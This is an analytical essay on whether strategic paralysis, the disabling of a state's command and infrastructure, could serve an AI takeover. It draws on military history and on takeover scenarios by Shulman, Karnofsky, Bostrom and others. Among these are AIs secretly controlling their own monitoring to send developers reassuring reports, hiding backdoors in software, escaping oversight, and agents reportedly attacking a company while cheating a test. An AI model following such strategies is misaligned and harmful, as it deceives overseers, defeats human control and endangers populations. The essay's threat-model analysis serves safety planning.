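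In 1994, Fadok borrowed a distinction between hierarchical and distributed command from the military writer George Orr. In a hierarchical style, the commander treats the whole force as an extension of himself, and information flows up to him. In a distributed style, units share information, settle conflicts among themselves and solve problems together, while the commander only guides them. Fadok forecast that if armies moved towards the distributed style, killing or silencing the leaders would achieve less, and attackers would have to cut the horizontal links between units instead.

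An army is harder to paralyse if its units can communicate directly with one another. If thirty units communicate only with headquarters, there are thirty links, all ending at headquarters. If each unit can also talk to every other, there are 435 more links, none of which passes through headquarters. Fadok did not expect armies to change quickly, and cited the futurist Alvin Toffler's view that armed forces would be the last organisations to give up hierarchy. He also assumed that units would still need to communicate with one another, but some armies have found ways to fight with very little contact.

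### Hezbollah in 2006

On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia movement with its own army, captured two Israeli soldiers on the border, and Israel went to war. The Israeli chief of staff, Dan Halutz, came from the air force, and a new Israeli doctrine had borrowed heavily from effects-based operations. The generals hoped precise bombing would convince Hezbollah's leaders that they had lost, without a large invasion. In *We Were Caught Unprepared* (2008), the US Army historian Matt Matthews describes how Israeli officers struggled to understand the doctrine's language, let alone turn it into orders.

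On the first night of the 2006 war, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Hezbollah's long-range rockets in little more than half an hour, and they later wrecked much of its headquarters district in southern Beirut. But Hezbollah kept firing short-range rockets at northern Israel, nearly 4,000 in 34 days, including more than 200 on the last full day. Its fighters in the south were defending villages they knew well, and they had stored food, rockets and ammunition in bunkers. They could fight for weeks without new supplies or orders, so Israel had few links, vertical or horizontal, to cut.

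Hezbollah also had a working chain of command, according to Stephen Biddle and Jeffrey Friedman, who interviewed Israeli participants for a 2008 US Army War College study. The rocket fire supports their conclusion. It almost stopped when Israel suspended most air strikes for 48 hours at the end of July 2006, and it stopped again at the ceasefire on 14 August. Hezbollah's units could fight without orders but obeyed the orders that reached them. In 2026, by contrast, Iran's foreign minister had to explain why isolated units had fired on Oman.

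Hezbollah kept its weapons and did not return the bodies of the Israeli soldiers until 2008, in an exchange. The border was mostly quiet for 17 years after the bombing, which may therefore have deterred Hezbollah without paralysing it.

In September 2024 Israel did much better by turning Hezbollah's communications against it. Hezbollah had issued pagers to its members because Israel could track their phones, but Israeli intelligence had arranged to supply the pagers and had hidden explosives in them. Thousands exploded on 17 September, and radios exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens, including children, and wounded about 3,000. Within ten days Israeli air strikes had also killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and several of his senior commanders.

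Doyle and colleagues had warned that the internet was open to this kind of attack, in which a part that stays in place does more harm than one that is removed. Hezbollah was badly disorganised for a time, and in November it accepted a ceasefire without getting the end to the war in Gaza that it had demanded. But it still fired about 250 rockets and other projectiles at Israel in a single day that month, and it was back at war by March 2026.

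### Mattis drops effects-based operations

The 2006 war also hurt the reputation of effects-based operations in the United States. In August 2008 General James Mattis, the Marine who led US Joint Forces Command, told his staff to stop using the term and the concepts behind it. The command developed ideas for all the American services, so his order mattered well beyond his own staff.

Mattis argued that the method required planners to predict how an enemy would react, which nobody can do reliably because people think and adapt. He also thought it encouraged headquarters to gather too much information and control too much, at the expense of subordinates' initiative. He blamed it for some of Israel's difficulties in Lebanon. But he accepted that some of its techniques could be useful against closed systems, such as power grids and railways, where engineers can measure the result.

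Air Force officers replied that Joint Forces Command had obscured a simple idea with jargon and then blamed the idea. They had a point, because Deptula's planners in 1991 had mostly asked whether Iraqi bunkers and power stations still worked, which fits Mattis's exception. Israel's failure also had other causes, including ground forces that had trained too little for this sort of war after years of policing the occupied territories. Still, Mattis's distinction was right, because an engineer can estimate how many substations a grid can lose, but nobody can similarly calculate what the defenders of a village will do once they have lost contact with Beirut.

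### Nuclear weapons without leaders

A more dangerous way for a nuclear power to survive the loss of its leaders is to arrange to retaliate without them. In "Nuclear Decapitation" (winter 1981–82), the political scientist John Steinbruner estimated that about 50 Soviet nuclear weapons would probably be enough to stop anyone from directing American nuclear forces to a coherent purpose. The United States had thousands of warheads at the time. Steinbruner added that some bomber crews, submarine officers and missile crews could still retaliate on their own, so paralysing the American command would not have made the Soviet Union safe.

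Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that American analysts had spent too much effort comparing missile numbers and too little studying the communications needed to use the missiles. He later warned that weak command systems pushed both sides towards launching as soon as they detected an attack, before they could be sure the warning was real. Leaders who expect to lose control within minutes have a strong reason to act at once.

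Governments tried to remove that reason in several ways. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force kept an aircraft in the air at all times with a general on board who could take over if headquarters was destroyed. President Eisenhower had already given some senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons after an attack if they could not reach the president. Declassified documents show that Kennedy and Johnson left that authority in place.

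The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 (David Hoffman, *The Dead Hand*, 2009). Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and its links to the leadership failed, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting firing orders to the surviving missiles. Perimeter's designers considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

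Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, thought it made war less likely, because leaders who trusted it could afford to wait when a warning was doubtful. His argument is serious and applies to other ways of making retaliation certain. But Perimeter could not have deterred an American president who was considering decapitation, because the Soviet government kept it secret.

Pre-delegation also makes it easier for someone to use a nuclear weapon by mistake. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and its crew could not tell whether a war had started. By one officer's account, the captain ordered the torpedo made ready before Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped to calm him down. Historians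 disagree about how close the captain came to firing, but the submarine remained dangerous after it lost contact with Moscow.

Suppose 200 launch crews have permission to fire if they lose contact with their government, and an attack on the command system also disables 99 per cent of them. Either of the two remaining crews could still destroy a city, although Baran's measure would not count them because they cannot reach anyone else. An attacker would need near-total success against people it may not be able to find, and it would learn whether it had succeeded only by waiting to see if anyone fired.

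North Korea has tried to deter attacks on its leadership by threatening nuclear retaliation. South Korea had openly planned such attacks, and in September 2022 North Korea passed a law that calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command and control of its nuclear forces. Outsiders don't know whether any machinery or standing orders exist to carry this out.

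## Which limits on paralysis would bind an AI less than an army?

Armies, air forces and hackers have rarely paralysed a whole country, and a few limits explain most of the failures. Attackers knew too little about the target, struck too few places at once, learned too slowly what their strikes had done, took too long to decide, ran short of support at home, or had to attack the enemy's systems from outside. An AI might escape some of these limits, but several of the best-known accounts of AI takeover don't rely on paralysis, so the limits matter more in some scenarios than in others.

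### Which takeover scenarios involve paralysis

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky argues that AIs no cleverer than people could still defeat them by outnumbering them. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person working from a computer can do. He roughly guesses that if it were built around 2036, training it would take 10³⁰ calculations and running it would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year.

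Karnofsky expects such AIs to behave well until they can act together. They would also need somewhere safe from shutdown, such as property that human allies rent for them. From there they could build overwhelming military equipment, release weapons such as engineered diseases, or hack into enough computers worldwide to disable or control most other people's equipment. Only the last resembles paralysis, because the others would defeat people by outgunning or killing them.

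Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, describes a takeover in more detail in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. The takeover begins on the computers that run the AIs. Those computers also run the software that trains and monitors the AIs, so AIs that secretly controlled them could send their developers reassuring reports while preparing the rest of the takeover.

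If the AIs then waited, countries might build largely automated armies, and one day an army would ignore its orders. This would be closer to a mutiny than to paralysis, because the government could still meet, decide and communicate but could no longer control its weapons.

If the AIs acted sooner, Shulman expects them to combine threats, deals and cyber attacks. They could threaten to release a disease that would kill most people, offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, and disable the forces of states that refused to join them. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, in which the Aztecs' local enemies did most of the fighting. Paralysis would be useful against the states that refused, but it would hinder the threats and deals, because only a working government can give in or keep a bargain.

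*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary, divides Nick Bostrom's account of how an AI could take over, from *Superintelligence* (2014), into four stages. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI takes over that work and becomes far more capable, prepares in secret, and finally carries out its plan openly. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, calls the change from cooperation to attack the "treacherous turn". Bostrom's AI might begin the open stage by killing everyone, which would make paralysis unnecessary. But an attacker who wanted to strike hundreds of targets in one morning, as Warden recommended, would also need to prepare in secret for a long time.

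An AI that wanted control might not have to stop a country from working. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes domination, in which AIs hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer feed themselves or build decent lives. Bales's term for the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation is disenfranchisement. Paralysing a government would disenfranchise its citizens for as long as the paralysis lasted, and a long blackout would incapacitate many of them. A government that obeyed AIs out of fear could still keep the power on. Bales also argues that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such power is speculative.

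The computer scientist Ernest Davis similarly accused Bostrom of assuming that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Davis pointed out that brains had grown a great deal before humans appeared, without giving any animal the dominance humans later gained. His objection applies to everything below, because an AI could be much better at analysis than any military staff and still face obstacles that analysis doesn't remove.

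### Knowing the target

American air strikes kept missing Iraq's leaders in 2003, mostly because of poor intelligence. Shulman thinks AI would largely solve this kind of problem. Billions of phones carry cameras and microphones, and AI could go through far more of their recordings than human analysts can. He also suggests that better analysis of sensor data might reveal hidden nuclear submarines and the lorries that carry mobile missiles, so that an attacker could destroy them first.

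Israel's hacking of Iranian street cameras has already shown that part of this works, although Israel also had human informants. Shulman's suggestion about submarines is still a forecast, and if an attempt failed, a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

An attacker with a better map of the target would still not know how people will behave. Israel and the United States knew where Khamenei was but misjudged what would happen after his death, and Russia misjudged Ukraine despite its surveys and agents there. An AI that had read millions of people's messages might predict their behavior better than the FSB did, but people under attack do things they have never discussed, like the businessman who proposed flooding the river Irpin. Shulman himself says that people resist persuasion and that propaganda is not a magic weapon.

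He may also expect too much from better aim. He attributes the lopsided losses in both wars with Iraq largely to smarter and better-targeted weapons, but Biddle found that Iraqi mistakes mattered too. An AI that improved its allies' weapons therefore could not count on such one-sided results against a competent army.

### Striking enough places at once

Skilled labour limits how many cyber attacks anyone can make. In 2015 hackers needed 19 months to prepare a six-hour blackout in Ukraine.

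Suppose a country's grid fails when 200 of its largest substations are out of action, each repair takes six hours, and each new attack takes an expert 20 hours. Keeping the grid down would take 800 successful attacks a day, or 16,000 hours of work. That would require 2,000 experts working eight hours a day. An AI that worked at the same speed around the clock would need fewer than 700 copies, far below the 300 million that Karnofsky imagined.

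Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate that advanced AI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the victim unable to retaliate with cyber attacks of its own. The victim would still have its missiles, so even this strike would not make the attacker safe.

Present evidence supports only part of the argument. Recent models have taken over simulated company networks without human help, but nobody was defending them. The calculation also assumes that there is always another way in. Engineers can fall back on manual controls, as Ukraine's did, and no number of copies can operate a switch that isn't connected to a network. More attackers would help most in the first hours, before people began disconnecting equipment.

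An AI would also have more targets than an air force usually does. The 1991 coalition had to deal with one country, while AIs trying to disable human resistance would face every government able to attack the computers they ran on. Shulman's AIs reduce that number by winning over some governments, which is another reason his scenario depends so much on bargaining.

### Seeing what the strikes did

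Poor damage assessment hampered the Americans in 1991 and the Russians in 2022. An AI inside a power company's network could see when the current stopped and when it came back on, without waiting for a satellite to pass over or a pilot to land. It could strike again as soon as a repair succeeded.

This is probably the most straightforward of the advantages, but there is little direct evidence for it. The main difficulty is that an attacker who cuts off a headquarters may also cut off its own view of the headquarters. The hackers who attacked Kyivstar in 2023, for example, destroyed much of the network they had been using. The people who matter most may also have left the network, such as staff working from paper maps in a cellar.

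Defenders can also deceive an attacker, as the Ukrainians did Russian planners in 2022. An AI could compare many more sources than those planners did, which would make deception harder, but a defender who knew which sources it was reading could corrupt several at once. The AI also could not observe intentions. Iranian missile crews kept firing under instructions they had received before the war, so an attacker monitoring their communications would have found them silent and might have mistaken that for success.

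### Deciding faster than governments

An AI could complete Boyd's decision loop far faster than a human staff because it would not need to brief a general, wait for a meeting or write orders. Copies with the same aims could also share what they learned immediately. There is some evidence that AIs can organise themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a test.

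RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about the human side from four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts.

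In the first round, the participants learned that a huge cyber attack had hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, investigators had established that AI agents were acting on their own. The agents had spread through computers around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

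Not knowing who had attacked delayed the participants' decisions most. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for war around Taiwan; if it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China; and if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They could not mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess would have had serious consequences.

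Other problems slowed them even when they agreed on an aim:

- They did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down only those.
- Private companies owned most of the systems, and foreign firms had made many of the robots.
- They could not estimate how much harm a shutdown would do to the economy and the public.
- In one run, participants realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephones and networks they would need to organise a response.
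- The government had no plan for any of this.

The participants also disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because some feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

The exercise is good evidence about which questions would delay officials, but weaker evidence about how long a real government would take, because Smith and colleagues designed it to expose gaps and the facilitators deliberately withheld the attacker's identity. The participants still identified steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications.

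People outside a national committee can also act, as the defence of Kyiv showed. An attacker that acts faster than the president's advisers may still have to act faster than thousands of technicians who can pull out a cable without asking anyone. The attacker's own decisions may also be less unified than they look, since different companies' AIs might have different aims. Bales thinks their cooperation would depend partly on what humans could offer them instead.

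### Outlasting public opinion

Worries about public opinion restrained the American bombing of Baghdad in 1991, and Vance blamed the war with Iran for his party's losses in 2026. A misaligned AI would have no voters or grieving families to answer to, and it might not care much about its own losses. Shulman points out that developers constantly create and delete copies of an AI during training, so the aims that persist through training probably don't include preserving any one copy. Threatening to destroy some copies would then be a poor deterrent.

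Shulman applies the same reasoning to guerrilla war. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, he argues, the Americans could destroy any fixed position but could not easily suppress local resistance within the moral, legal and reputational limits they accepted. AIs that controlled a territory could watch its inhabitants through their phones and punish rebels at once, so he thinks an uprising would come too late. But an attacker still trying to paralyse a country does not yet control its territory, and people can leave their phones behind, as Saddam's ministers did.

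No evidence yet shows how an AI would behave in a long war. The nearest human comparison is Russia, whose government worries much less about public opinion than America's does. It has bombed Ukraine's power system for years without getting its terms accepted, which suggests that ruthlessness lets an attacker continue but does not make the victim give in.

An AI might also have less time than a government. Shulman thinks some AIs would act early because newer models would soon replace them, or because they risked being discovered. If an AI's human allies were doing much of the fighting, their patience would also matter.

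An AI not bound by the limits on killing would also have less reason to choose paralysis. Governments have wanted to spare lives partly because their citizens and allies would object to slaughter. An AI with no citizens or allies to object would spare people only if its aims gave it a reason to, such as needing their labour.

### Attacking from inside

Every attacker in the earlier cases had to gain access to the target. Bombers had to get past air defences, and hackers spent months looking for an opening. Companies and governments, by contrast, are installing AI in their own systems. Karnofsky expects AIs to help make decisions in companies and perhaps to operate robots, cars and military aircraft, with people paying for the access. RAND analysts have warned that robots running advanced AI would add to the national security risk, although they expect the benefits of capable robots to outweigh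 the risks in many settings.

Shulman adds that AIs may write the software for the next AIs and for the machines they control, and could leave hidden weaknesses in it. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, mentions the precedent of Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson explained in 1984 how he could hide a secret login in the tool that programmers used to build Unix, so that nobody reading Unix's own code would find it.

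Israel's exploding pagers and Russia's agents in Ukraine show what insiders can add to an attack. An AI inside the defender's systems would also be more disruptive to remove than an outside hacker. Engineers can cut off a hacker and carry on, but people who stopped trusting the AI in their factories, hospitals and drones would have to switch off equipment they relied on. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted to unplug vulnerable infrastructure in every run, but worried that doing so would itself cause a catastrophe. Defenders could therefore cause much of the paralysis themselves, even if the AI had compromised only some of the machines.

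The strongest doubt is whether AIs could get that far unnoticed. Russia's agents faced occasional checks, and many backed out when the invasion began. Shulman thinks AIs planning a takeover would have a much harder time than human conspirators, because developers can test them constantly, put them in staged situations where betrayal seems to benefit them, and train them to reveal what they find. He calls their position "astonishingly difficult". Even so, he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at about one in four or one in five.

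## Which limits would still bind an AI?

Misaligned AIs that tried to black out every country at once would cut the power to the computers they ran on. An air force that blacks out an enemy's cities doesn't face this problem because its own country still has power. The AIs' other difficulties resemble those of human attackers, though some would be worse for an attacker that had to beat everyone.

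### Power, chips and people

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself as well. People run the power stations and make the spare parts that AI depends on. The processors it runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few key firms at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of particular engineers, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

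Paralysis would spare the engineers who make chips, but they can't work without electricity, transport and telephones. An AI that tried to avoid harming its own suppliers would have to give up many of the best targets, because a large substation that feeds a defence ministry may also feed a data centre.

The AI could get around this limit by replacing the workers before it attacked. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, proposed a way to measure progress towards this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asks when AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. That would take robots to mine quartz, etch chips, build power stations and repair one another. She thinks AIs will more likely than not reach this point within ten years.

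The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within twenty years below 10 per cent, and his median guess is fifty years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the two disagree mainly about robots. Lee says robot hands are far cruder than human ones and that a robot that breaks down every week is not worth buying. He once wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but six years later most places still don't have them, though the company that makes them is much bigger. Cotra thinks poor software holds robots back more than poor bodies do, so better AI could make today's designs much more useful.

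Lee also thinks that if all the chip industry's employees vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart it. Cotra answers that chipmakers have good reason to train AI on those jobs long before workers disappeared, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her forecast depends on abilities that no AI has yet shown, while Lee bases his doubts on industries he has watched. But even on her timetable, the hard part of a takeover that didn't rely on people would be automating the economy, which would take years and happen largely in the open.

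Cotra, however, thinks AIs could plausibly control the world while still depending on humans for important physical work. Workers might wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Lee agrees that this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he hopes people would refuse. He thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs people on site.

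Cotra guesses that the present population of AIs also depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could perhaps find enough workers by coercion or bribery. Until then, it would need to keep a large part of the economy running. It would have to stop governments and armies without stopping ports, power companies and chip plants, even though they all use the same grids and networks.

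### Nine nuclear powers

An air force usually attacks one country, but an AI that wanted to end human resistance by paralysis would have to stop every state that could hit back, including the nine with nuclear weapons. If it had a 95 per cent chance of disabling each of the nine, and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of disabling them all. At 99 per cent for each, it would still have about a 9 per cent chance of failing. A single missile crew or submarine acting on authority it already had might be enough to make the attempt fail.

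The strongest reply is that retaliation requires knowing who attacked and where to strike them. A missile crew that has lost contact with its government has a list of targets in enemy countries, and an AI running on rented servers around the world would not be on it. Officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also struggled to determine whom to blame. A threat that deters the United States or China might therefore do little to deter an AI that expected them to blame each other.

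An AI that cut off a nuclear power's leaders would still be harmed by any nuclear war that followed. The most advanced chip plants are concentrated in Taiwan, and a nuclear exchange would destroy many power stations and data centres no matter where the first missile came from. An AI that understood this would have good reason not to cut those leaders off.

An AI could also take over one country first. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, describes an AI that does this, builds up its robots there, and only then releases biological weapons against everyone else. If the country had nuclear weapons, its neighbours might hesitate to attack it, much as they hesitate to attack North Korea. The AI would have to do less at the start, but its first step would be closer to a coup than to paralysis, because it would need the country's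 factories and officials to keep working.

### After the repairs

Paralysis ends once the attacker stops striking and engineers repair the damage. An AI inside many networks might undo repairs for a long time, but people would rebuild with equipment it could not reach. To win, the AI would have to use the interruption to take control of something.

Armies usually hold down a population by occupying the country. Quinlivan's estimate for Iraq in 2003 was about one soldier for every fifty residents. At that ratio, holding down eight billion people would take 160 million soldiers or robots. Manufacturers make perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, according to Cotra. If output doubled every year and no robot ever broke, they would need about fourteen years to build 160 million.

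The problem is probably smaller than the ratio implies. An AI that could watch people through their phones would need fewer patrols, and it might only have to guard the places most important to it. If it had money, it could hire guards. Occupiers have relied heavily on local officials, as the Allies did in Germany in 1945. An AI that controlled a government's records, payments and messages might persuade many officials to keep working as usual, and some might not know that anything had changed.

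All these methods of holding control need working institutions. A police force can't enforce an AI's orders while its radios are dead and nobody is paying its officers. An AI that wanted to rule through a state would be wise to disrupt it for a few hours at most, as the United States did in Venezuela when it seized Maduro.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues that an AI would be under no time pressure after a takeover, because humans who had lost control would probably never get it back. That is reasonable if the AI already has its own factories and robots. But paralysis alone doesn't justify the claim, because French, Ukrainian and Iranian commands all recovered at least partly within weeks.

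### No dress rehearsal

American bombers failed to stop Germany's ball-bearing industry in 1943, but they could return to Schweinfurt four months later with long-range fighter escorts. A misaligned AI might not get a second attempt, because its great advantage would be that people had trusted it with access to their systems, and a failed attack would end that trust.

An AI would also have trouble practising. AI Impacts points out that an AI could not be sure it could run a supply chain until it tried, and that people would notice it making its own chips or running its own grid far more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It could rehearse some parts of an attack without raising suspicion, because evaluators already set models to break into simulated company networks and it could learn from those tests. But no simulation can reliably show how the staff of a thousand power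 companies would behave during a real attack. Russia misjudged this kind of human response when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

This objection is weakest in assuming that failure alerts everyone. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they moved around the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. They used exposed logins to get into at least four public services. People reacted once they knew, and within weeks a member of Congress was calling for a kill switch. But four days would be ample time for an attacker that needed only hours to disable a control room.

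Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that by September 2026 AI companies were building emergency brakes, but researchers did not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

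A small failure may therefore lead to investigations and new safeguards, but not to a general shutdown of AI. An AI could survive several such failures, especially if each looked like the fault of one company's model, but probably not a failed attempt to black out a continent.

### Would paralysis spare lives?

In Iraq in 1991, the loss of electricity may well have killed more civilians than the bombs did. A worldwide stoppage would be worse in one respect, because no unaffected country could send help. Ukraine kept its grid running partly with foreign transformers and imported power, and Iraqis eventually got medicine and spare parts from abroad. If pumps, lorries and pharmacies stopped in every city at once, a city of ten million people would run short of clean water within days.

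An AI that wanted to spare people could keep the stoppage short or leave the water supply alone, but whether it would want to is disputed. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses at the death toll if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He would expect about half of the people now alive to die, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He calls the topic very speculative and his notes low-effort, but he explains how he reached the numbers.

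Greenblatt sees three ways in which a takeover could kill people:

- The AIs' later industrial expansion might make the Earth uninhabitable. He puts the chance of this killing a large share of humanity at about 25 per cent, including a 15 per cent chance of extinction.
- Killing might help the AIs to win power or keep it. If the expansion did not cause extinction, he would expect this to kill about a quarter of people, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.
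- The AIs might actively want people dead. He gives this an 8 per cent chance of causing mass death.

The dangers overlap, so the figures can't simply be added together. Greenblatt thinks the first danger is smaller than many people assume, because keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources they could eventually reach by less than a billionth. Even very slight concern for people might be enough to make the AIs accept that. One reader who broadly accepted this reasoning put the chance of an AI caring even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of about 85 per cent.

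Only the second danger bears on paralysis. A slight concern for people would not restrain an AI that needed to kill in order to win. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more, because they would find it harder to be confident of winning while most people were alive. An AI without overwhelming strength might also kill after a takeover to remove the threat from survivors. But he notes that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies during the transition.

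Strategic paralysis appeals most to an attacker that can't destroy its enemy outright. But the weaker an AI is, the more it has to fear from survivors once the power is back on. This is a reason to doubt that an AI takeover would take this form.

The researcher John Clark Levin thinks a takeover would probably end with either few deaths or almost nobody left. He argues that people would fight rather than wait while machines boiled the oceans, and that either they would stop the AI or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He puts the expected death toll, given a takeover, at about 89 per cent.

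Levin also compares society to a patient whose body compensates for an illness until it suddenly can't. Hospitals, factories, power grids and armies keep deaths down during a disaster, and when they fail, deaths jump. An attack meant to paralyse a country would remove several of these protections at once. If he is right, even an AI with no wish to kill could cause far more deaths than it intended.

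Levin's claim that people would resist has plenty of historical support, including Kyiv in 2022. His conclusion that resistance leaves only two outcomes is weaker. Most of the indigenous population died after the Spanish conquest of Mexico, largely of disease, but the Spanish wanted the survivors' labour and had no reason to kill them. An AI that still needed human workers would be in a similar position. Levin's reasoning applies better to an AI that had already replaced them.

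Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, studied with colleagues whether an AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that they could not rule extinction out but thought it would be extremely hard to achieve, even for an AI that was trying, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. In that sense humans are a dispersed target, as is an AI that has copied itself widely.

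### When the AI is the target

Large models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and a rogue AI would probably copy itself to as many more as it could reach. Vox concludes that shutting it down might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three ways the United States might respond, on short notice and without help, to an AI that had spread around the world and threatened the survival of the government or of humanity.

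The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and antennas on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long and perhaps destroy the small components attached to it. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth, which would leave about 50 volts across the same antenna. Data centres, the main target, tend to have that sort of protection, so the pulse might leave them undamaged while damaging the power grid, whose long lines pick up much more energy.

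One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but Vermeer estimates that the pulse would be near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres directly under the blast. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would therefore take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attacker would also have to stagger the explosions so that the atmosphere could recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes.

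Vermeer adds two objections that would matter even if the pulse worked. People would lose the computers and electricity they needed to keep fighting, while the AI might restore itself from backups or shielded machines. Other nuclear powers would also see dozens of American warheads exploding above their territory, which would look like the start of a nuclear war. He thinks the option is probably not viable.

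The second response is to shut down the internet, which would not destroy the AI but would stop its copies from spreading and coordinating. This is strategic paralysis with the roles reversed. Vermeer examines three ways of doing it:

- The large networks that carry traffic between all the others could stop announcing their routes, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. But many of these networks are based outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller ones.
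- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. There are twelve operators, and nine have headquarters in the United States. Other machines keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could simply use the numbers.
- Governments could physically disconnect the places where networks meet, along with undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, and private links and satellites would still be working.

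The planners who attacked Baghdad's telephones in 1991 had the same problem, because each time they cut one cable they found another. Vermeer thinks switching off the root servers might be the most practical of the three options, but it would hinder an AI least, since website names exist for people's convenience. Any shutdown would also interrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services, and people would have to organise the AI's removal without the internet.

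The third response is to fight the AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needed. He also describes a hunter/killer AI that would find copies of the rogue system and delete them. Both would have to be as good at breaking into computers as the rogue AI. The hunter would also have to stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that restraints strict enough to guarantee this might make it too weak to win. The hunter's main advantage would be computing power, since its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to use whatever machines it could find.

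He considers these tools more promising than the other two responses but also the most speculative, because nobody has built them. Limited computing power would also constrain dispersed copies of the AI. A copy on a few stolen machines may survive, but it can't think as much or run as many attacks as it could in a large data centre. Dispersal would make the AI harder to kill but probably less dangerous, at least until the copies could communicate again.

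Vermeer looked only at measures that one country could quickly apply worldwide. He left out cutting the power to particular data centres or isolating particular networks, although he thinks these would usually be better where people could identify the targets. They depend on catching the AI before it has spread, or on agreements that let many countries act together. He therefore recommends that governments plan for them in advance, and he puts even more weight on preventing such a crisis, since he found no reliable way to end one.
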